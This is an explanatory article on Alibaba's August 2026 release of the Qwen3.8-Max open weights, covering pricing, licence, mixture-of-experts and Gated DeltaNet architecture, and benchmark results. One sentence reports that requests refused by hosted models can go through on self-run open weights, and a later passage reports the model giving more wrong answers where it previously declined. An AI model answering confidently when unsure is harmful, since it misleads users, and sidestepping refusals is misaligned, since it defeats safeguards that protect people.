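# The release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights in August 2026: contents, licence, hardware and uptake

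## Background: hosted models, downloadable weights and Alibaba's Max line

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Smaller Qwen models had been free to download for years, but until the summer of 2026 Alibaba only rented out access to the biggest and most capable ones, which are labelled Max. Customers sent text to a Max model running on Alibaba's computers and got text back. In August 2026 Alibaba published a downloadable version of its newest model, Qwen3.8-Max, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

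### Renting a model and holding it

A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. A company that trains a model can keep the file and sell access through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to the company's servers. The customer then pays for each token (a word or piece of a word) sent or received. Or the company can publish the file, in which case the model has open weights.

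Renting a hosted model is cheap to start with. In May 2026 Alibaba priced Qwen3.7-Max, the last Max model before Qwen3.8, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. A customer who sent in a 10,000-token contract and got back a 2,000-token summary paid four cents, with no machine to buy and nothing to install. But VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously* pointed out that a business using the model had to trust Alibaba Cloud with its data and could not work offline. VentureBeat also warned American and European buyers that they could reach the model only through servers in China. That may be too strong, since the sample code in Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.7*, lists addresses for Alibaba's service in Singapore and Virginia as well as Beijing.

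Someone who holds the weights can use the model without sending documents off their premises. They can also decide what people may ask of it, study how it works inside, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch about a rival Chinese model, points out that some requests that a hosted American model refuses will go through on a model whose weights the user controls. Holders of the weights usually don't get the training data or methods. Alibaba has not disclosed either for Qwen3.8-Max, so "open weights" is a more accurate term than "open source", though companies and newspapers use the two interchangeably.

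Most users never download a model's weights, even when they are free. Running a model locally can cost thousands of dollars in hardware and takes expertise, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI firms scaled up on open-source models*, so people pay a host to run it for them. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, compared this to staying in a hotel instead of building one. Companies other than the one that trained the model can also host it. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) mentions two American firms that do this, Groq and Fireworks.

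For ordinary customers, the main gain from open weights is a choice of hosts. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from The Batch, predicts that competition among hosts will push prices down, and adds that customers can pick a host that retains none of their data. Customers can choose between privacy terms as soon as several hosts offer the model, but lower prices may take longer. When the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

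### Parameters, tokens and bytes

A model's size is its number of parameters. Small models have a few billion, and the largest open ones now have more than two trillion.

Models read and write text in units called tokens, and providers bill by the token. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". One token covers roughly three to four characters of English, or 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Qwen3.7-Max had a context length of one million tokens, or three to four million characters of English, about the length of *War and Peace*.

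Nearly all of the largest open models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE). Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. The parameters used to process a token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation the token needs. The machine still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may use different ones. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active (the "A" in its name), so it does roughly as much arithmetic as a 95-billion-parameter model but needs enough memory for all 2.4 trillion.

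How much space that is depends on precision, the number of bits that store each parameter:

| Precision | Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Size of one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2 | 2 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 1 | 1 GB |
| FP4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 GB |

Real downloads are close to these figures. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) lists the largest open Qwen3.5 model at 397 billion parameters and 807 GB, or slightly over two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters, but its 1.56 TB download is less than twice as large because Moonshot published it at a little over half a byte per parameter. Quantisation, which converts a model to lower precision after training, reduced one of the smallest Qwen3.5 models from 4.57 GB to 1.27 GB. It can also reduce quality, since each number becomes a coarser approximation of the original.

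Developers mostly get these files from Hugging Face, an American website where anyone can publish a model. Each model has a page with a description, the files and usually a licence. Its address combines the publisher's name and the model's, as in Qwen/Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and most software for running models can fetch the files automatically from that address. ModelScope is Alibaba's counterpart, which the Qwen team recommends to people who cannot reach Hugging Face. Users also upload modified versions of models, called derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family.

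### A closed tier in an open family

Alibaba built that following with its smaller models, which it released mostly under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification. It handled its top models, the Max line, differently. The Batch dates the line to January 2025, but the name is older. In 2024 the Qwen team was offering a model called Qwen-Max-0428 through an API, a website and an app, and had already released the weights of its Qwen1.5 models up to 110 billion parameters.

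Qwen2.5-Max followed on 28 January 2025, again available only through an API and a chat website. In the announcement, the Qwen team said it had compared its base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions) with open models such as DeepSeek V3 because it had no access to the base models of its proprietary American rivals. Outsiders likewise had no access to Qwen2.5-Max's base model.

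In August 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). The open models did cover the range of sizes and media, but they did not include the flagship. The next month Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which had over a trillion parameters and was again available only through an API and chat. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* called it the company's largest and most capable model to date. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, released in April 2026, and Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, were also closed.

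Earlier Max models were also closed, so VentureBeat's description of the closed release of Qwen3.7-Max as a pivot was not quite right for the Max tier. The change was in the open models below that tier, the largest of which went from 397 billion parameters in Qwen3.5, in February 2026, to 35 billion in Qwen3.6, in April. The Qwen team's list of open releases includes no Qwen3.7 model. For anyone who relied on downloads, the gap between the open models and the best ones was growing, and one developer whom VentureBeat quoted asked Alibaba to "give us the weights eventually".

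Most outside observers attributed the turn to closed models to financial pressure. Luz Ding (2026), in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, reported for Bloomberg on 2 April that Alibaba had released three closed models in three days. She linked this to weakness in its e-commerce business and to price rises of up to 34% for its cloud and storage services. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* described the same pressure across the industry. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, was also closing a model, and Chinese labs had far less investment to spend than American ones. The newsletter put Gulf investment at about $100 million for two Chinese labs, against some $15 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI.

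According to the South China Morning Post, Alibaba's cloud business earned single-digit profit margins, while American companies with closed models earned 40 to 50 per cent, because a company can set the price of a model that only it can run.

Junyang Lin, who led the Qwen team and had pushed for it to release open models, resigned in early March 2026, and several colleagues left with him. Willison thought a reorganisation had triggered the resignation but could not confirm it. The departures fed speculation that Alibaba was giving up on open releases, but they can't explain the closed Max tier, which had existed throughout Lin's time in charge.

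Others thought the talk of a reversal was exaggerated. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* described a hybrid strategy in which Alibaba sold some models and gave others away, and the company said it would go on releasing open models. Free models bring in customers who rent Alibaba's machines to run them, and the South China Morning Post (which Alibaba owns) noted that cloud revenue had been the company's biggest source of growth since 2024, the year after it began releasing open Qwen models. Fortune added that Chinese developers in general were short of computing hardware, and that publishing weights let them leave much of the work of serving users to cloud companies abroad. On this view, Alibaba had good reason to keep releasing small models but much less reason to release its best one, as long as customers would pay extra for it.

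### July 2026: Kimi K3

That condition became harder to meet on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that Alibaba has invested in, announced Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context length of one million tokens. Moonshot began selling access immediately, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It published the weights under its own licence on 27 July, making K3 the largest open-weight model released at that point.

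Buyers of API access have to take a lot on trust, as the eleven days between the two dates showed. While K3 was available only through Moonshot's service, The Batch could only estimate its active parameter count, which it put at 50 billion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the published figure as 104 billion, about twice the estimate.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, scored higher. The next-best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 51. When The Batch compared scores on the index again in August, K3 had 60 and Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max had 47. Alibaba was now withholding a model that was clearly weaker than one its customers could download, although Qwen3.7-Max was still cheaper per token.

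Florian Brand, who hosted *Open models recap* with Lambert, said in it that just loading K3's weights took a whole node of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, the processors that run these models. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs. He expected the need for so much hardware to make further training "super hard".

Demand for open models was strong even before K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use. Companies were choosing them for routine coding, summaries and customer service, where a cheap model does well enough. Alibaba had no model in the top five, although it had the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face.

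Three days after K3's announcement, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights. Nathan Lambert, Brand's co-host, called this "a big change", but he did not expect the model to have as much impact as K3 or GLM-5.2, because Qwen's big models had never ranked as high among their competitors as its small ones.

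## From API launch to published weights

### The July preview

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and said that a finished version would follow soon.

Customers could use the preview through Token Plan, an Alibaba subscription that started at 35 yuan (about $5) a month, or through Alibaba's coding platform Qoder and a related product, QoderWork (李, 2026). These services charge in credits, and customers could not buy the preview by the token. As an introductory offer, the preview used up credits at a tenth of the normal rate by day and at an even lower rate at night. CometAPI (2026), which sells access to many developers' models, noted on 20 July that Alibaba had not set a standard price per token. It warned developers not to work one out from the credits or assume that Qwen3.7-Max's price would carry over.

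The headline of 李's article ranked the new model second only to Claude Fable 5 in coding. The scores Qwen later published on the model's Hugging Face page support that ranking on some tests and contradict it on others. On FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, Qwen3.8-Max scored 73.5, second to Fable 5's 88.8. On DeepSWE 1.1, another software engineering test, it scored 56.6, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0), Fable 5 (70.0) and the older Claude Opus 4.8 (59.0).

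### The API launch on 3 August

The finished model went on sale on Monday 3 August. Alibaba (2026) announced that developers anywhere could use it through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, the cloud division's service for renting models, and that the weights would follow the next week. Quartz reported that the model was available through QwenCloud, the official API service for Qwen models. QwenCloud accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a customer of either company could try the new model without rewriting much software. On the same day, Alibaba opened a public test of QwenWork, a workplace assistant that runs on Qwen3.8.

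Alibaba dates the launch to 3 August, but some sources, including *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, give 2 August. The difference is due to time zones. A Chinese news report on the launch, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (于, 2026), appeared at 11:05 on 3 August in Beijing, when it was 23:05 on 2 August in New York and 20:05 in California.

To show what Qwen3.8-Max could do, Alibaba said the model had worked on a software project for 16 days without human help. The resulting program, oh-my-cli, is public on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 于 put the number of saved changes at 265. Outsiders could inspect the program more than a week before they could download the model.

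Alibaba also said that Qwen3.8-Max narrowly beat Kimi K3 on key benchmarks (Nusca, 2026, *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*). Artificial Analysis scored K3 higher on its Intelligence Index, with 60 points to Qwen3.8-Max's 58, though Qwen3.8-Max gained 11 points over Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. It placed fifth, behind four versions of Claude.

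Alibaba's shares rose on the news. In Hong Kong they gained 7% on 3 August to close at HK$125.2, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 4)* (2026). In New York they gained more than 4% the same day, Raghunath (2026) reported in *Alibaba Stock Gains After Unveiling Powerful New AI Model*.

This rise came nine days before the weights were published, so it can't have been a reaction to that. It is weak evidence even of how investors viewed the plan to publish them, which Alibaba had announced two weeks earlier. Investors were also learning about the price, the first leaderboard results and the launch of QwenWork, and the daily figures don't separate the effects of each.

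### What Alibaba charged

At launch, Alibaba charged customers abroad $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and customers in China 12 and 36 yuan, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Cached input, which is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse, cost an eighth of the normal input price, or $0.25 per million tokens abroad and 1.5 yuan in China.

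The 10,000-token contract and 2,000-token summary that cost four cents with Qwen3.7-Max cost 3.2 cents at the new price. If the customer asks a second question about the contract while it is still cached, reading it again costs a quarter of a cent instead of two cents. The bill can be higher than this because Alibaba charges the output price for the model's reasoning (the working it writes out before it answers).

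"Abroad" turns out to be too simple a description. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, a price list from early September, has different rates for different service regions:

| Service region | Qwen3.8-Max, input / output | Qwen3.7-Max, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 12 / 36 yuan | 12 / 36 yuan |
| Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo ("Global" service) | 12 / 36 yuan | 12 / 36 yuan |
| Virginia ("US" service) | not listed | about $2.50 / $7.50 |
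| Singapore | $2 / $6 | about $2.50 / $7.50 |

The price fell only for customers of the Singapore service, by 20%. In Beijing, the price of Qwen3.7-Max carried over, although CometAPI had warned that it might not. The July preview has no comparable price because its users paid in discounted credits and the price list has no entry for it.

The rates for Qwen3.8-Max apply to prompts of any length up to one million tokens. Alibaba had charged two-thirds more for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview once a prompt passed 128,000 tokens.

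Chinese coverage compared the new model's prices with those of expensive American models. *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026) put the Singapore prices at 40% of Anthropic's input price for Claude Opus 5 and 24% of its output price. They were also below the $3 for input and $15 for output that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3. But Qwen3.8-Max generated more tokens than its rivals for the same work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it cost $1.13 per task, against $0.86 for K3 and $0.54 for Qwen3.7-Max.

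Other Chinese models were far cheaper. Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had released V4-Flash three days earlier at $0.14 and $0.28 per million tokens. The model averaged three cents per test.

### The weights on 12 August

Alibaba released the weights on schedule. According to Qwen's news list on GitHub, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B became available on Hugging Face and ModelScope on Wednesday of the following week, 12 August. It was the team's first open release since Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April, and its first ever from the Max tier.

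Several reports give 13 August instead, seemingly because journalists wrote the story up after midnight and used the new day's date. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026), for example, is timestamped 00:22 on 13 August and puts the announcement on that day. ModelScope announced the release late in the evening of 12 August, Beijing time, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). It was then also 12 August in the United States, so time zones do not explain this discrepancy.

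Qwen released the weights for download nine days after the API launch, compared with eleven days for Moonshot's K3. As with K3, outsiders had to guess at parts of the design in the meantime. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) said only that the model might use Gated DeltaNet, a technique that earlier Qwen models used to save memory on long texts. The page Qwen published with the weights confirmed that it does.

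Alibaba's announcement on 3 August described a model that accepts images and up to a million tokens, and promised "model weights" without mentioning any difference between them and the hosted product. The published weights handle only text and lack some of the hosted product's other features. They also came with a custom licence that sets revenue thresholds, after Reuters had reported on revenue sharing on 7 August.

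### Why Alibaba opened a Max model

Alibaba has said very little about its reasons for releasing the weights, and gave none in the launch announcement. On the Hugging Face page, the Qwen team wrote that the new generation followed "widespread community adoption" of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. That is a reason to publish another open model, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba chose one from the tier it had always kept closed. Zhang wrote in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Alibaba and MiniMax, another AI developer, aimed to cut costs and remove barriers for developers, but did not quote anyone at Alibaba on this.

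Outsiders offered fuller explanations. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that closed models are essentially products, while open ones create ecosystems because developers can download them and build on them. Ma said this is worth more to a model's maker in the long run than API sales alone. Ma also thought that American restrictions on advanced chips had pushed Chinese companies away from closed systems that need huge amounts of computing power. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Oman Observer that open models helped meet businesses' demand for affordable, transparent AI.

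These arguments apply to Chinese developers in general, and they applied equally in May, when Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. By July, however, the competition had changed. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* described the release as a strategic shift and noted that Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba stayed out. 李 cited a report in The Information that MiniMax was also planning an open model, with 2.5 to 3 trillion parameters.

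Competition is probably the best explanation of the change, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The three days between K3's announcement and Alibaba's preview were far too short to train a model of this size. K3 may have led Alibaba to publish the weights of a model it already had, or it may only have hurried an announcement that Alibaba was going to make anyway.

Qwen continued to sell API access after releasing the weights. On the open checkpoint's download page, Qwen recommends using the model through an API and describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as the "official version", with more features.

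### Later Qwen3.8 releases

Alibaba had announced a second open model, Qwen3.8-27B, along with Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* places both weight releases within a week of the API launch, which is too early. Qwen's news list dates the smaller model's release to 14 August, two days after the larger one's.

The smaller model has 27 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the open checkpoint, and can run on a consumer machine. It still scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, five points more than the closed Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba published it with all its features under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, so it came with fewer restrictions than the flagship.

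Qwen3.8-Flash-Next followed on 26 August. Alibaba presented it as an early look at the design of Qwen4, its next generation of models, so that developers could prepare their software. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, gave its size as 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and ran compressed copies on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* noted that the 125 billion excludes a large lookup table for short sequences of tokens, which brings the total to 176 billion. This time Alibaba used the Qwen Community License 1.0 instead of Apache 2.0, and one user asked why on the model's page (Qwen, 2026).

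Alibaba next updated the Max model on 2 September, for API customers only. The new version, qwen3.8-max-0902, was a snapshot, meaning a fixed version of a hosted model with its date in the name. Nordqvist (2026), in *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools*, described it as better at coding, reading charts and documents, and using other software. Alibaba charged the same for it as for the August version.

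TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that the snapshot had gained 22 points on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, putting it first with 1,691. A 22-point lead on this kind of scale means winning about 53% of direct comparisons, so the snapshot was only slightly better than the August version, at least at building web pages.

TechNode listed only Alibaba's own services and API as ways to use the snapshot. Alibaba appears not to have published weights for it, or for any later Max version, by early December 2026. The open checkpoint is still the 12 August model, and the September improvements are available only through Alibaba.

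## What the download contains and what it leaves out

### Two sets of files

Alibaba published the open checkpoint in two Hugging Face repositories, Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in BF16 precision and Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8 in FP8. Each holds the complete model, so a user needs only one. The user guide *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B* from vLLM, an inference engine (software that loads a model and answers requests), gives the sizes as 4.45 and 2.27 tebibytes, or about 4.9 and 2.5 TB. At one gigabit per second, the BF16 files take eleven hours to download and the FP8 files five and a half.

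Besides the weights, the download contains small configuration files with the model's dimensions and default settings. One of these defaults limits the engine to the 20 most likely candidates when it picks each new token.

The download contains the weights of the post-trained model, which has learned to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Alibaba doesn't appear to have released the base model. Without it, researchers can't apply their own post-training from scratch or measure what Alibaba's post-training changed.

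### One token's path through the model

When a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, the engine splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 248,000 and looks up a list of 8,192 numbers for each token. Each of the model's 92 layers adjusts these lists in turn. The model then uses the last token's final list to calculate how likely every token in the vocabulary is to come next. The engine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

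Qwen arranges the layers in 23 groups of four. The first three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a form of linear attention, and the fourth uses full attention. Both kinds bring in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" in the contract may then carry information about "the tenant" in the previous sentence.

Every layer then has a mixture-of-experts step, which works on each token separately. Each layer has its own 512 experts and its own router, a small network that scores those experts for the token. The engine runs the ten experts with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that every token uses, and adds up the results. Over all 92 layers, a token goes through 920 experts chosen by routers and 92 shared ones.

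The dimensions on Qwen's page show where the parameters are. If each expert consists of the usual three grids, each 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, it has about 50 million parameters. The 513 experts in each of the 92 layers then have 2.38 trillion parameters in total, or 98% of the model. Each token uses eleven experts per layer, or 51 billion parameters across all layers. The other 44 billion of the model's 95 billion active parameters are nearly all in the attention layers, with a few billion in the vocabulary.

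The files also include a component for multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens ahead so that the model can write faster.

### Why it mixes two kinds of attention

In a full-attention layer, the model calculates a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, weights each earlier token by how well its key matches, and adds up the values using those weights. If the user asks about the contract's notice period, the query can match the key for "90" on page two, however many pages follow.

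This is precise because every earlier token stays available, but it takes a lot of computation. The 10,000th token needs about 10,000 comparisons, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the total. A text of 262,144 tokens takes about 34 billion comparisons for each of the layer's 64 attention heads, which work in parallel. The keys and values also take up more memory as the text grows.

A GDN layer keeps a table of fixed size instead. For each token it calculates a key *k*, a value *v* and two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. It then updates the table *S*:

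S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The first term (the "gated" part) shrinks everything already in the table, so old information fades. In the second term, αSk is the value that the faded table returns for the key *k*. The layer subtracts this from the new value *v* and writes the difference (the "delta") into the table, with β setting how strongly. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up *k* afterwards returns exactly *v*. For example, if the contract first gives a notice period of 60 days and an amendment changes it to 90, an ideal update replaces the 60 instead of storing a blend of the two.

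Each of the layer's 128 value heads has a table of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is, so doubling the text only doubles the work. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8*, an article from the developers of another inference engine, reports that the layers also use a short convolution, which blends each token with the few just before it.

GDN's fixed-size table can't hold everything. A detail that looked unimportant on page two may have faded by page 200, when the user asks about it. LMSYS describes the three-to-one mix as a balance between the efficiency of linear attention and good performance on long texts. The 69 GDN layers reduce the computation needed, and the 23 full-attention layers can still retrieve the exact detail.

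Alibaba had already used this design in Qwen3.5. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes the design as a combination of Gated Delta Networks and sparse experts. The open checkpoint is about six times as big as the largest Qwen3.5 model, and its configuration file still uses Qwen3.5's name for the architecture.

Alibaba launched a successor, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026. It also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 71 billion are active. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), reports that Alibaba redesigned the attention, the connections between layers and the token embeddings. Outsiders can't inspect the new design at full size because Alibaba kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

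### How the open checkpoint differs from the hosted model

The two versions compare as follows:

| | Open checkpoint | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images and video |
| Output | Text | Text |
| Reasoning before answering | Always on, at three levels | Optional, at the same three levels |
| Context length | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | One million tokens by default |
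| Tools | Whatever the operator connects | The same, plus Alibaba's built-in tools |

The largest omission is vision. Users can't restore it by changing a setting, because the files don't include the parts that process images. vLLM found no vision section in the configuration file and no vision tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) in the index. AMD's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B Quark MXFP4*, the page for its compressed copy of the FP8 version, also lists text as the only input.

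According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba trained the model on text and images together from the start and taught it to check its own work visually. When the hosted model builds a web page, it can look at a screenshot and notice that a button covers the text. The open checkpoint can read only the page's code and any error messages, and an overlapping button often produces no error. The download alone also can't turn floor plans into 3D interiors or rebuild a website from a single screenshot, both of which Alibaba advertised in its launch announcement.

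A less important restriction is that operators can't turn off reasoning on the open checkpoint, as they can on the hosted model. The checkpoint writes out its reasoning before every answer, even if the user only wants to know whether an email is a complaint, which makes simple jobs more expensive. Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or extra high (the default).

The download supports a million-token context, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* also listed this among the things missing. The default limit is lower, but vLLM gives a start-up command that raises it to 1,010,000 tokens if the operator has enough memory. Some operators will need to raise it, because Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the answer on long tasks with many steps. Together these come to 393,216 tokens, 1.5 times the native context length, before counting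 the user's own text.

It is less clear how well the model works near the new limit, because the only long-text test for which Qwen states a length, MRCR v2, uses texts of up to 256,000 tokens. In this test, a model has to tell apart eight similar passages within a text. Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.9, just below GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.8.

The open checkpoint can use tools even though it comes with none built in. It can generate requests to run a search or a program, and vLLM's start-up commands include support for such requests. But the operator has to provide the search engine or the machine that runs the program, whereas Alibaba provides these for users of its built-in tools.

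Qwen describes the hosted model as "based on" the open checkpoint, which doesn't establish whether the two have identical language weights. They may have been identical in August, but Alibaba has since trained the hosted model further for the September snapshot. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* noted that the changelog had no new benchmark table, so customers could not tell from it how much the model had improved.

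### Alibaba's own benchmark scores

Qwen's Hugging Face page for the open checkpoint lists results on 31 benchmarks. The column for the new model is headed "Qwen3.8-Max", but Qwen doesn't say whether it tested the downloadable files or the hosted product. Several of the coding tests used a context length of 256,000 tokens, which the open checkpoint can handle, so the checkpoint's scores on those tests may be close to the published ones.

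Six of the results, including some where the model trails, are:

| Benchmark and task | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench: reimplementing AI research papers | 93.0 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 82.8 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: work at a command line | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro: changing real software projects | 67.7 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
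| NL2Repo-Bench: building a project from a description | 55.9 | 69.4 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert academic questions | 43.6 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 |

Qwen3.8-Max came first on six of the 31 benchmarks and tied for first on a seventh. Its best results were on PaperBench, IFBench and tests of finance, law, health and wide-ranging web searches. It beat Qwen3.7-Max on all 31, by 35 points on the coding test DeepSWE 1.1 but by only 0.2 on the science test GPQA Diamond, where all five models scored between 92 and 95.

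Five of the benchmarks are Alibaba's own. Four are coding tests with Qwen in their names, and the fifth, CoWorkBench, covers office work in fields such as finance and law. Alibaba chose the tasks and could have trained the model on similar ones. Even so, Qwen3.8-Max didn't come first on any of the five. Fable 5 led four and GPT-5.6 Sol led the other.

Qwen didn't run every model with the same software, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. On tests with many steps, a model works through a harness, a program that passes it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. A better harness can raise a model's score. For Terminal-Bench, Qwen ran its own model in Anthropic's Claude Code and averaged ten attempts. For the other models, it took the best published scores, which came from the harnesses Terminus 2 and Codex. On the web search test WideSearch, it used its own harness for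 Qwen models and Claude Code for the rest. Qwen3.8-Max led that test by 81.9 to 81.2, a gap too small to mean much when the harnesses differ.

Other choices affect single rows. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and retested all the models, so those scores can be compared with one another but not with scores published elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the PaperBench entries. Qwen also warns that Fable 5's results may include fallbacks, in which another model answers the question.

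Alibaba supplemented the scores with demonstrations, which The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes. In one, the model spent about five days working from a research paper about choosing training data. It started without the paper's code, reproduced all six main results, and then tried 18 ideas of its own. It beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The reproduction is more impressive than this gain, which is worth less than one problem and had a fair chance of arising by luck among 18 attempts.

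The model was also tested on a past competition to identify what customers wanted, based on their messages and screenshots. Alibaba said in its announcement that the model "outperformed human participants". It finished ahead of 458 of the 526 human teams, so 68 did at least as well.

Two of the tasks tested planning over hundreds of steps. The model cut an encryption circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678 in about 500 rounds of changes. It also ran simulated online shops for a year, negotiating with suppliers, including 152 scammers, and turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252. The next-best model, GLM-5.2, ended with about 28% less. These results come from Alibaba's own runs of Qwen3.8-Max. Users of the open checkpoint would have to supply a harness and repeat the tasks to find out whether it does as well.

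### Independent results

Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8-Max was a large improvement over Qwen3.7-Max. On GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing their answers to realistic work tasks, it gained 468 points to reach 1,739, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. A gap that size means the new model would win about 94% of comparisons with the old one. But it took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, so at least some of the gain probably came from working longer.

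Qwen3.8-Max is also more likely than Qwen3.7-Max to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, both models answered about 31% of questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, Qwen3.7-Max answered 23% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. Qwen3.8-Max answered 40% of them wrongly, which works out to about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions on the test, up from 16. Qwen's table has no test of this kind, so the Hugging Face page doesn't show the change. Qwen3.8-Max also scored two points lower on a test of combining information from long texts.

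Qwen3.8-Max did better on τ³-Banking, in which a model handles requests from simulated bank customers. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a score of 51.3%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, though Qwen3.8-Max failed almost half of the requests.

On Arena, the model started in fourth place for building web pages, with 1,667 points to Claude Opus 5's 1,686 and Kimi K3's 1,675. It was second for vision, with 1,301 points to Fable 5's 1,315, but that result doesn't apply to the download, which can't be run on the vision test.

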